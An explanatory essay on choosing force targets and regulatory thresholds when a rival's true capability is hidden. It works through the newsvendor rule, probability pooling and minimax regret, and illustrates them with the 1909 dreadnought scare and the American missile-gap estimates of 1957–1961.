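# Setting targets and thresholds against a rival's hidden capability

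## Choosing a number when the rival's number is hidden

Governments and companies often have to set a number based on a rival's capability that they cannot observe. A navy plans its battleships against a foreign fleet that is still being built. An export office decides how powerful a computer can be before its sale needs a licence, without knowing what the buyer's own industry can already make. Estimates of the rival's capability usually exist, but experts usually dispute them. Planners commonly pick one estimate and aim above it to be safe. This makes the number less likely to be too low but more likely to be too high. Economists have had an exact rule for balancing these two errors since the middle of the twentieth century, though they devised it for deciding how much stock to hold.

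The British Admiralty used the tactic in early 1909. Britain's policy, the two-power standard, was to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. The Admiralty's planners had assumed that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts, the large new type of battleship, by the spring of 1912. Then reports came in that German yards were gathering material in November 1908 for ships that were not due to be started until April 1909 under the published timetable. The Admiralty raised its estimate for 1912 to 17, and possibly 21, against 18 for Britain. After a public panic and months of argument in the cabinet, the government agreed to a large building programme. Germany actually had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

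A hidden figure is the true value of a rival's capability, which the person choosing a number cannot observe, such as the size of the German fleet of 1912. A published estimate is a guess at the hidden figure by an agency, a company or an outside researcher. The figure of 17 became a published estimate when Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, gave it to the House of Commons. A target is a level of capability that a planner aims to reach, such as the size of the British fleet. A threshold is a level at which a rule, duty or permission starts or stops applying, such as the computing speed above which an exporter needs a licence.

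A forecast gives the likelihood of each value of the hidden figure, with no safety margin added. The margin is the distance between an estimate and the target or threshold that somebody chooses from it. McKenna's speech included a partial forecast. According to The Spectator (1909), he admitted that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building, then called the 17 ships certain by the autumn of 1912 and probable by the spring.

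### The rule for a target

Setting a target too low and setting it too high seldom do equal harm. The shortfall cost is the harm from each unit by which the target is too low, and the excess cost is the harm from each unit by which it is too high. For the Admiralty, a shortfall meant losing control of the North Sea, followed by invasion or starvation, while an excess meant spending money on unneeded ships.

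The newsvendor rule takes its name from the textbook version of the problem, in which a newspaper seller must order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth analyzed a bank's cash reserves in much the same way in 1888. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Marschak, Arrow and Harris, 1951) gave the modern treatment, in which the best stock depends on the distribution of demand, the cost of an order and the penalty for running out.

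The reasoning goes one unit at a time. Write *X* for the hidden figure, *t* for the target, *s* for the shortfall cost per unit and *e* for the excess cost per unit. A planner who has got as far as *t* considers adding one more unit. If *X* is no higher than *t*, the extra unit is surplus and costs *e*. If *X* is higher than *t*, the extra unit closes part of a gap and saves *s*. So the unit is worth adding as long as *s* times the probability of a gap exceeds *e* times the probability of a surplus. The planner stops at the lowest *t* for which

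P(*X* ≤ *t*) ≥ *s* / (*s* + *e*)

The rule is to choose the lowest target whose probability of matching or exceeding the rival's hidden figure reaches a required level. That level is the cost of a shortfall divided by the sum of the costs of a shortfall and an excess. When the two costs are equal, the level is 0.5, and the planner aims at the median of the forecast. It is 0.75 if a shortfall costs three times as much as an excess, and 0.9 if it costs nine times as much. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a planner can use the rule without knowing what either error costs in money.

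In an invented example, three agencies estimate a rival's missile force at 200, 400 and 800. The planner gives these estimates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right, and thinks that being one missile short is three times as bad as having one too many. The target should therefore be the smallest estimate with at least a 0.75 probability, or 3/(3 + 1), of matching or exceeding the rival's force. That probability is 0.5 for 200 and 0.8 for 400, so the planner sets the target at 400.

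The expected penalties support this. Suppose each surplus missile carries a penalty of 1 and each missing missile a penalty of 3. A target of 400 has a 0.5 chance of leaving a surplus of 200 and a 0.2 chance of leaving a gap of 400, so its expected penalty is 100 + 240 = 340. A target of 800 never leaves a gap, but it has a 0.5 chance of leaving a surplus of 600 and a 0.3 chance of leaving a surplus of 400, so its expected penalty is 300 + 120 = 420.

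Suppose the planner reads another report and changes the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The probability that the hidden figure is at most 400 drops to 0.7, below 0.75, so the target becomes 800. The expected cost is now 440 for a target of 400 and 360 for a target of 800. Moving a tenth of the weight from the lowest estimate to the highest has doubled the target, while the weighted average of the estimates has risen only from 380 to 440.

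| Target | Expected cost, weights 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Expected cost, weights 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 540 | 720 | 1,800 |
| 400 | 340 | 440 | 1,200 |
| 650 | 390 | 390 | 450 |
| 800 | 420 | 360 | 600 |
| 960 | 580 | 520 | 760 |

The jump is somewhat less alarming than it looks. Part of it comes from putting all the weight on three points. If the planner spreads each weight evenly over a range around its estimate (100 to 300, 300 to 500, and 500 to 1,100), the same change in weights moves the target from about 467 to 600. The loss from picking the wrong side is also modest near the tipping point. Aiming at 800 when 400 is best costs an extra 80, and so does aiming at 400 when 800 is best, which is under a quarter of the total either way. The two targets differ a good deal in the kind of cost they carry, and two officials who agree on every number in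 the table could still disagree about which kind is worse. At 800 the cost comes entirely from surplus missiles, while at 400, under the original weights, most of the expected cost comes from a one-in-five chance of being 400 short.

The cost ratio deserves as much scrutiny as the weights, and usually gets less. Under the original weights, the best target is 200 if a shortfall and an excess are equally bad, 400 if a shortfall is up to four times as bad, and 800 beyond that. A planner unsure whether the ratio is two or three should choose 400 either way. But if the ratio could be three or six, the best target could be 400 or 800, and better intelligence about the rival may not settle which.

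The rule also rests on assumptions that may not hold in arms planning. It assumes that each further unit of gap adds the same loss as the last, which is doubtful if falling 300 short already loses the war. In that case the fraction no longer applies, and the planner has to work out the expected loss for each candidate separately. The rule also assumes a single choice with no second chance. Britain had long had a second chance, because, as Seligmann describes, its shipyards could build more ships than anyone else's and build them faster. It could wait for a rival to start and still finish first, so a shortfall did little harm if the yards could make it up in time. By 1908 Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, believed that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year, when the Admiralty put the British maximum at six. Seligmann thinks this evaluation doubtful, but if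 it was right, Britain could no longer safely wait, and a shortfall would do more harm than before.

### Where the weights come from

The example took the weights as given. In practice, someone has to derive them from conflicting reports, which statisticians call pooling. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that no single process is best in all circumstances, and later work has mostly tried to identify which process suits which circumstances.

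Two simple methods are to average the experts' probabilities, or to multiply them together and rescale the results so that they add up to one. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) allows that averaging may be right when experts contradict each other and somebody needs a compromise, and that multiplying suits independent data about the same quantity. The choice of method can change the target. Suppose that two analysts each put 0.2 on 200 missiles, 0.5 on 400 and 0.3 on 800. Averaging leaves these probabilities unchanged, so with a fraction of 0.75 the target is 800, because the probability of 400 or fewer is only 0.7. Multiplying gives roughly 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24, which raises the probability of 400 or fewer to about 0.76, so the target is 400.

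Which is right depends on how the analysts reached their views. If they started with no preference among the three values and worked from separate evidence, their agreement on 400 is itself evidence, and multiplying is correct. If both read the same intercepted telegram, the second report adds nothing to the first. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes the general point that the correct rule depends on what the numbers represent and how the sources are related, so anyone applying one may need a record of which evidence each source has reused. Published estimates of a rival's capability seldom come with such a record.

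The 1909 reports show how hard the question can be even with good sources. Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, reported that Germany had placed contracts early. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and now a director of the arms firm Vickers, walked out on the ice in front of a shipyard at Danzig and saw the keel of a battleship whose contract was not due for weeks. An Argentine commission that had toured the German yards told the Admiralty much the same. Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, confirmed the early contracts at the end of March, when he admitted in the Reichstag that he had promised two in advance to get a better price.

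Several separate witnesses agreed that Germany had ordered ships early, so the Admiralty had good reason to be confident about that. But the hidden figure was the number of finished ships Germany would have in 1912. On that question the witnesses were much less independent than they seemed, because they had all looked at shipyards and gun factories. The delays came from a cumbersome procurement system and from late deliveries of armour plate by a supplier with a monopoly. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. Seligmann finds little sign in the surviving papers that the Admiralty had allowed for either problem. More visits to shipyards would have made the Admiralty more confident without correcting its estimate.

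Pooling is further complicated when a source has something to sell. In 1906 H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, told the government that Krupp, the main German gunmaker, was greatly enlarging its plant. His firm stood to gain from higher naval spending, and the Controller of the Navy asked for confirmation "from an unprejudiced source". That was sensible, because a report should change the weights only to the extent that its author would have been less likely to make it if it were false, and a salesman may report a growing threat either way. But a self-interested report can still be true. Krupp was expanding, and the Admiralty already knew this from its own visitors.

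### Choosing without weights

Some planners will refuse to assign probabilities to disputed estimates. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) reports a common criticism that decisions based on subjective probabilities are only as good as those probabilities, and that another person's probabilities would lead to a different decision. More data often resolve this disagreement, since people who start far apart move closer together as evidence accumulates. But when the available kind of data leaves a range of values open however much of it arrives, the starting probabilities continue to affect the decision. A planner whose rival hides the decisive facts is in roughly this position.

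Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, sets out the main alternatives. A decision maker who can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world picks the action with the best average result. One who can't can use either maximin or minimax regret. Under maximin, they choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Under minimax regret, they choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an action does in a given state than the best action for that state.

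In the missile example, a planner who uses minimax regret needs only the ends of the range, 200 and 800, and the cost ratio. The largest regret for a target of *t* occurs either when the rival has 200 missiles, where the regret is *t* − 200, or when the rival has 800, where it is 3 × (800 − *t*). Raising the target increases the regret at 200 and reduces the regret at 800, so the best target is 650, where both are 450. Jiang, Netessine and Savin (2007), in *Robust Newsvendor Competition*, give the general formula for a seller who knows only the lowest and highest possible demand. The seller orders a weighted average of the two, which here is a quarter of 200 plus three quarters of 800. They also point out that a seller who thought every value in the range equally likely would order the same amount, so minimax regret gives the planner the same target as assuming that every number from 200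 to 800 is equally likely.

Maximin needs more care when it is applied to arms instead of shops. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the seller's worst case is weak demand, so a maximin seller stocks the least that customers could want. An arms planner's worst case is a strong rival, and a maximin planner who counted each rival missile as a serious harm, whether or not it was matched, would consider only the 800 and build 800, even if nobody thought that figure likely. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) reports the common complaint that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic, and treats minimax regret as a reasonable choice for someone who finds it difficult to state probabilities.

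A target of 650 is attractive because its expected cost in the table is 390 under both sets of weights. A committee split between them could adopt it at an expected cost 50 or 30 above that of the target each camp thinks best. Its weakness is that only the highest and lowest estimates affect it. If a fourth agency publishes an estimate of 1,600 and the planner includes it in the range, the minimax-regret target rises from 650 to 1,250. A planner who uses weights could give the new estimate 0.05, taken from the weight on 800, and keep the target at 400. Anyone with an interest in a high target, such as Mulliner, would therefore much rather deal with the planner who has no weights. That planner must still decide which estimates are credible enough to include, which is a judgement about probability that the criterion was supposed to avoid.

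*Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* works out the best order for a seller who knows a few facts about demand, such as its average and spread, but not the full distribution. Orders based on distributions that assume as little as possible beyond those facts perform well when judged by regret.

None of these approaches leads to a target above the highest estimate, yet planners do set such targets. In the example, a target 20% above the highest estimate of 800 is 960. The additional 160 missiles are surplus under every estimate, so they raise the expected penalty by exactly 160 under either set of weights. Increasing the penalty for shortfalls does not justify the higher target, because a target of 800 already prevents them all.

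The legitimate argument for 960 is that all three agencies' estimates may be too low. Because that is a claim about the hidden figure, it belongs in the weights, where people can examine it. If a shortfall is three times as bad as an equal excess, the planner would have to put more than a quarter of the probability above 800 to justify a target higher than that. In 1909 the true figure was below the lowest estimate.

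### Thresholds, where the safe side may be below

Rounding up to be safe can do harm when the number is a threshold. For example, an export rule may require a licence for computers faster than a set ceiling. The export office would like to put the ceiling at the speed of the best machine the rival can build, on the theory that selling anything slower gives nothing away, but that speed is hidden. If the ceiling is too low, exporters need licences for machines the rival could have made at home, and they lose sales for no gain in security. If it is too high, exporters can sell the rival machines better than its own without a licence.

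Suppose the estimates 200, 400 and 800 are now speeds, with their original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that wrongly leaving a unit of speed uncontrolled costs three times as much as wrongly controlling one. The newsvendor formula still applies, but setting the number too high is now the worse error. The fraction is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25, and the lowest estimate whose cumulative weight reaches it is 200. The expected cost is 180 at a ceiling of 200 and 380 at a ceiling of 400. The export office should therefore regulate down to 200, although the missile planner built up to 400 with the same beliefs and just as much fear of the rival. If lost sales were the worse error, the fraction would return to 0.75 and the ceiling to 400.

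*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) states that the best level of protection to buy against an uncertain quantity is a quantile of the forecast (a value that the quantity stays below with a given probability), and that the ratio of the user's costs determines which quantile. Its examples come from electricity, where a trader bidding into the market and an operator holding reserves for the grid can start from the same forecast and rightly choose different numbers.

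An analyst who raises an estimate of a rival's capability "to be on the safe side" makes a force target more cautious but an export ceiling less cautious. The problem is worse for a threshold pegged to the rival's current capability, because any reassessment of the rival changes what the rule permits.

### Stacked margins and reacting rivals

So far one person has had both the estimate and the cost ratio, but in a government several people handle the number. Suppose an estimator believes the rival has 400 missiles and reports 520, adding 30% in case the agency has missed some. The planner takes 520 for a plain estimate, adds 30%, and proposes 676. The official who approves the plan adds another 30%, which raises the number to 879.

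Each of the three has raised the estimate by 30%, which looks moderate, but together they have multiplied it by about 2.2. The target is now above the highest published estimate, though nobody decided that it should be. Under the original weights, the expected cost of 879 missiles is about 499, compared with 340 for 400 missiles. The waste would be easy to prevent if everyone knew about the others' margins, but they can't tell whether an estimate has been padded just by looking at it.

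Stacked safety margins are hard to document because people rarely write down how much they have added, but the 1909 record suggests that the British added caution more than once. Seligmann finds that the Admiralty consistently put the worst possible interpretation on its news from Germany, so the figures of 17 and 21 were already cautious. Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, still wrote to the King's assistant private secretary that "we must have a large margin against lying". If he meant a margin on top of those figures, he was allowing a second time for a danger that his own staff had already taken into account.

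A margin can also go wrong because the rival reacts to it. A state may well build more missiles because its opponent has, whereas the newsvendor's order does not change how many papers customers want. Suppose two countries start with 100 missiles each, and each aims for 20% more than the other has. The first builds up to 120, the second answers with 144, the first goes to 173, and the second to 207. Each force grows by 44% from one round to the next, because 1.2 times 1.2 is 1.44. After five rounds the second country has 619 missiles, but its lead is still 20%, as it was after the first round, and it will lose that lead at the first country's next turn. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, described the nuclear build-up in similar terms, as action and reaction.

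The growth depends on the product of the two sides' target ratios. If one side is content with 80% of the other's force while the other insists on 120%, the product is 0.96 and the forces slowly shrink. Overestimates raise the product. When both sides want a 20% lead and both also overestimate the other by 10%, each aims for 1.32 times the other's actual force, and growth rises from 44% a round to 74%. A margin that would only be wasted against a passive rival gives a reacting rival a reason to build. A planner who expects a reaction should therefore include the rival's response in the excess cost, which lowers the fraction and with it the target.

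Real rivals may not fully behave like this. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, British naval building took account of German battleships by 1908, and the scare of 1909 led to a massive programme directed against Germany. It adds that British building continued to reflect the defence of a worldwide empire, so Britain was never reacting to Germany alone. Germany was far short of 17 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 and did not reach 21 until after the war had begun. The limited capacity of shipyards and armour suppliers can keep a country's fleet well below the calculated level. The 44% is best read as the rate at which two such policies would drive each other if neither side ran short of anything.

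### Keeping the margin out of the forecast

Keeping the forecast separate from the margin prevents stacking. The estimator reports how likely each value is, without adding a margin. The person responsible for the decision then states how bad each kind of error would be and applies the rule, which adds the margin once. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) takes the same approach to sales forecasts. It treats the whole distribution as the forecast and any single number drawn from it as a decision that should be justified by the losses at stake. Even the average is such a decision, since it is the best single number only when losses grow with the square of the error.

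Separating the forecast from the safety margin has two other advantages. The same forecast can serve a force planner and an export office, who need margins in opposite directions. People can also check an unpadded forecast afterwards. If an agency says 17 and the true number is 10, that is an intelligence failure if the agency believed 17, but not if it believed 13 and added 4 for safety.

Padding can be unintentional and can look like ordinary prudence. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, wrote in 1909 that what mattered was what the Germans could do if the need arose, not what they said they had done or intended to do. This replaces an estimate of how many ships Germany would have with an estimate of the most it could have. The higher estimate has a margin built in, and nobody can subtract that margin later because it was never added as a separate figure.

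People who brief ministers object that officials may ignore an unpadded forecast, and this objection has some support. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, people order too close to the average demand, even when the costs justify ordering more or less, so an official given an honest forecast may well add too small a margin. In 1909 the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, dismissed the evidence of secret German building as "contractors' gossip". An analyst who expects a minister to cut every figure by a quarter has an obvious motive to add a third beforehand.

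Padding an estimate works only while the minister does not know about it. A minister who suspects padding will discount every figure, including the honest ones, and may be wrong to do so, as Lloyd George was about the early contracts. In January 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, signed a joint statement and let it be known that they would all resign if the cabinet ignored them. This made it politically harder for the cabinet to choose a low number. It did not require anybody to raise the 17, and as far as the record shows, nobody did. Seligmann quotes a private letter in which one of the Sea Lords gives a colleague the same 17 and 21 that the Admiralty was giving ministers. Few analysts can threaten to resign together, but any of them can state the consequences of a shortfall alongside the forecast, even if some ministers will ignore that too.

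## The missile gap and the size of the American missile force, 1957–1967

In the late 1950s the United States faced the Admiralty's problem, with missiles in place of battleships. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to an American city in about half an hour, and no defence could stop it. American planners wanted to know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had and how many it would soon have. From 1957 until the summer of 1961 their intelligence agencies gave them estimates that were far too high, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The agencies corrected the estimates in September 1961, while the government was deciding how many missiles of its own to build. It eventually built 1,000 of the main type, the Minuteman. How much the wrong estimates contributed to that total is still debatable.

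A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies on a question of national policy. In these years the head of the CIA submitted it, and a board of intelligence chiefs from the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and several other bodies approved it. A chief who disagreed could add a footnote with his own numbers and reasons. Readers with the right clearance therefore saw both the main estimate and the dissents, which was more information than McKenna gave the House of Commons in 1909.

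### Why the number was hidden

Foreigners could not enter most of the Soviet Union, and citizens who talked to them risked the attention of the secret police. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of papers on the missile gap, Western agencies had no spies with access to the missile programme for most of the 1950s. Analysts could work out a rocket's size, weight and range from its tests, using radar in Turkey and radio signals intercepted from missiles in flight. But the tests revealed little about how many other missiles were on launchers elsewhere.

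The first Soviet ICBM flew successfully in August 1957, and Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took advantage of both successes. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. Even two of the CIA's leading missile analysts, in a June 1959 paper on these statements, accepted as fact that mass production had begun. The rival itself now had an interest in looking strong, just as an arms salesman in 1906 had an interest in making the rival look strong.

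The best independent check was the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters and had begun crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. It photographed the main test centres well but missed most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have placed missiles. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests and partly in the hope of an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 before it could reach one of its targets, a suspected missile base at Plesetsk in the north. The loss ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

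### The estimates beside the count

An earlier mistake about bombers contributed a good deal to the first large number. Fred Kaplan describes it in a chapter of his history of nuclear strategy that Bird and Bird reprint. At an air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. It then calculated from the factory's floor space, an assumed second shift and an assumed second factory that the Soviet Union could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. The figure looked right because American targeting studies had concluded that a Soviet attack on the United States would need about that many.

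CIA economists found the error in the Bison estimate by studying the numbers painted on the aircraft's tails. The numbers they saw ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the true output was about half the estimate.

In November 1957, shortly after Sputnik, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, the Air Force kept the 500 from its bomber estimate and replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs". That may oversimplify slightly, but there was no direct evidence for the figure. As with the bombers, the estimators had started from what an attacker would need and assumed that the Soviet Union was building it.

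The board approved four more estimates between February 1960 and September 1961, all from the CIA: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The estimates count launchers, because a missile without a launcher is no use in the opening hours of a war. The mid-1961 figures for August 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the actual numbers come from later CIA analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

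| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | All agencies | – | 500 missiles by the end of 1962 | – |
| February 1960 | Main estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| | State Department | between CIA and Air Force | – | between CIA and Air Force |
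| June 1961 | Main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Main estimate | 10–25 | – | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

Until the summer of 1961, every estimate of the Soviet missile force was too high except the Army and Navy's "a few". The 1909 estimates had all been too high as well. The June 1961 estimate is the most striking because its first column describes the force that existed that month, rather than a forecast, and the main figure was still 12 to 25 times too high.

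The difference between the CIA's and the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missile numbers mattered less for policy than its size suggests. In August 1960 the CIA and its partners worked out what the Soviet Union could attack under each estimate. Under the Air Force's numbers, a first salvo could severely damage most bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, by about mid-1961, and under the CIA's numbers it could do so by late 1961. Under the Army and Navy's numbers, it could devastate large cities but not threaten the bomber bases in the same way. An official who averaged the CIA and Air Force figures, or chose between them, would have reached the same alarming conclusion. Only one who took the lowest estimate seriously would have seen that there might be no emergency.

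### What produced the spread

All the agencies had much the same evidence, and very little of it. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be putting missiles. It could confirm only one, the test range. It rated four others possible and twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

The Air Force took this as a failure to look hard enough. In June 1961 its intelligence chief argued that the agencies could expect to find only a small part of the programme, because Soviet secrecy was so strict and so much of the country had not been photographed. He believed that there were 10 to 15 operational sites and suspected 20 more areas. If some of those proved false, he wrote, others would undoubtedly take their place. He also held that Soviet leaders wanted to eliminate the United States as the main obstacle to a communist world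 and would need clear military superiority to do it, which gave him a reason to believe in missiles nobody had found.

The Army and Navy drew the opposite conclusion from the same gaps in the evidence. The missile weighed about 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, burned fuel that it could not store for long, and depended on railways. Its launch sites would therefore be large construction projects, and the two services thought American intelligence would have noticed many of them. They also knew that the Soviet Union usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or alongside the first operational one, and none had appeared there until 1960. The Army's intelligence chief had complained in August 1960 that much of the evidence was negative, and that his colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed it as insufficient.

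The main estimate of June 1961 was a compromise. The CIA and its allies on the board thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four operational sites, but they estimated 10 to 15, and hence 50 to 100 launchers. Their main reasons were their sense of the programme's tempo and their judgement of how much they had probably missed. Most of the number thus came from an allowance for undetected sites, which they had no way of measuring.

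Some of the caution was deliberate. In August 1960 the Army's chief thought that the Soviet Union had only an emergency ability to fire a few missiles, probably from its research facilities, but he considered it "prudent to assume" a working force for planning purposes. A year later the Army and Navy called their own forecasts for 1962 to 1964 "prudent and reasonable" projections. Their estimate of the current force was almost exactly right, but they accepted most of the majority's reasoning about growth, so even their forecasts were somewhat high. Readers could not tell how far the figure of 50 to 100 reflected deliberate caution rather than belief.

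In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief argued that policymakers needed estimates of both the largest missile force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. He put the first at 200 and the second at 75 to 125. Both figures were far too high, but presenting them together was a good idea because it lets a reader decide how much to spend on protection against the larger force. For most of the missile-gap years, officials had given Congress only the larger kind of estimate, and had compared what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build. That comparison could show a gap even if the two countries had identical programmes.

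In January 1960, Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, told Congress that earlier estimates of the Soviet missile force had described a theoretical capability, while the new ones described what the Soviet Union would probably do. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing that followed, asked why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, answered that better evidence accounted for much of the fall in the estimates, and there was some support for this. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by July 1959 but had counted only 25 by August, so it had dropped the idea that the Soviet Union was running a crash program. But the senators were used to estimates that included a hidden margin, and when officials removed it, the change looked like a trick.

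The armed services' interests also influenced their estimates. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which would belong to the Air Force, while a small Soviet force would leave more money for the Army and Navy. Many officials therefore dismissed the Army and Navy's low estimates as self-serving. The Navy's head of intelligence had earlier refused to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, so the Navy's success in 1961 may owe something to a habit of guessing low. But the reasons the two services gave in June 1961 were specific and mostly right.

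In the summer of 1958, a contractor that stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile strength helped draw attention to a real inconsistency in the intelligence. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, had contacts in the Air Force who believed that the Soviet Union was testing many more ICBMs than the CIA reported. He told Senator Stuart Symington, who raised the claim with Dulles in late July and brought Lanphier to a second meeting on 6 August. The intelligence staff searched for the missing tests and found none, so the count stayed at six. Convair had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service. Six tests could not lead to 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, as the agencies had estimated, so either the count or the estimate was wrong. Symington blamed the count, and on 29 August he told Eisenhower that the intelligence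 agencies were wrong. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff slowly concluded that the estimate was wrong instead.

The dispute also distorted the work of analysts who thought they were being careful. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force, checked their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of the estimated 500, which seemed a generous margin for error. But from 1959 they received estimates only from the Air Force and the Strategic Air Command, and Kaplan believes that almost none of them knew other agencies were predicting as few as 50. Testing a range of assumptions gave them little protection because their sources had left out the low estimates.

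British intelligence estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than American intelligence did, using very similar, perhaps identical, raw evidence. Later research on the British papers attributes this largely to different assumptions, which supports the view that the American error was one of interpretation and could have been avoided without more or better intercepts. But for most of the period the British did relatively poorly on the shorter-range missiles that could reach Britain, so their method was not better in general.

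### Proving that the missiles were not there

CORONA, the satellite programme that settled the question, returned its first film in August 1960, after a long run of failures. That one mission brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though its pictures were much less sharp. In December a second mission photographed Plesetsk. In June and July 1961, pictures from satellites with improved cameras revealed two ICBM complexes.

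Other evidence pointed the same way. On 24 October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at the test range, killing many officials and technicians. Moscow announced only that the head of the rocket forces had died in an air crash, but analysts noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to the range, and agents later reported an explosion. From this and from test launches early in 1961, analysts learned that the Soviet Union was developing a smaller missile with storable fuel, and so had good reason not to build many of the first kind. Earlier estimates had assumed that a missile still being tested would be widely deployed, which now looked doubtful. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence working for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent.

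Bird and Bird observe that the agencies had the difficult task of proving a negative. A photograph of empty forest proved only that there was no missile site in that forest, so the value of such photographs depended on how much of the country they covered. By September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where deployment was most likely.

The estimators thought a typical site had four or six launchers, so a force of 50 would need about ten sites. If each site had an even chance of lying in a well-covered area, the chance that the photographs would miss all ten was roughly one in 1,000. If there were only two sites, the chance of missing both was one in four. The photographs were therefore strong evidence against a large hidden force but weak evidence against a couple of undiscovered sites. The main estimate of September 1961 was 10 to 25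 launchers, and the CIA explained the upper end as an allowance for "a few other complexes" still undetected.

The calculation assumes that the Soviet Union had not placed its sites to avoid the cameras and that analysts would recognize a site when they saw one. Some officers of the Strategic Air Command denied the second assumption, arguing that the missiles were hidden in barns, medieval monasteries and odd buildings in remote places. No photograph could refute this claim, which should have counted against it. The CIA's analysts had a more practical objection. They had asked American contractors what it takes to deploy a missile force, and concluded that 500 missiles would involve many factories and up to half a million construction workers, who would have been much harder to hide than the missiles.

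The Air Force still dissented in September, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. That was less than half its June figure but still more than ten times too high. The majority's forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 is the only one in the table that contains the true figure for that year.

### From the estimates to a thousand missiles

The United States was meanwhile deciding how many Minuteman missiles to buy. The Minuteman burned solid fuel, stood ready in an underground concrete silo, and was cheap enough to buy in bulk. The largest request on record is for 10,000, which writers usually attribute to General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command. The evidence for it is thin. Gresham gives the number in a popular history but mistakenly describes the missiles as an expected Soviet force. Kaplan writes, less precisely, that the Air Force argued for several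 thousand ICBMs. The Air Force's formal proposals in 1961 were in the low thousands.

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in January 1961, proposed close to a thousand missiles. In David Halberstam's account of the Kennedy administration, *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), some White House advisers told the president that 450 would serve as well as McNamara's 950. McNamara agreed, and when Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, he answered that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress and survive. The planned total rose and fell for several years before settling at 1,000 in late 1964.

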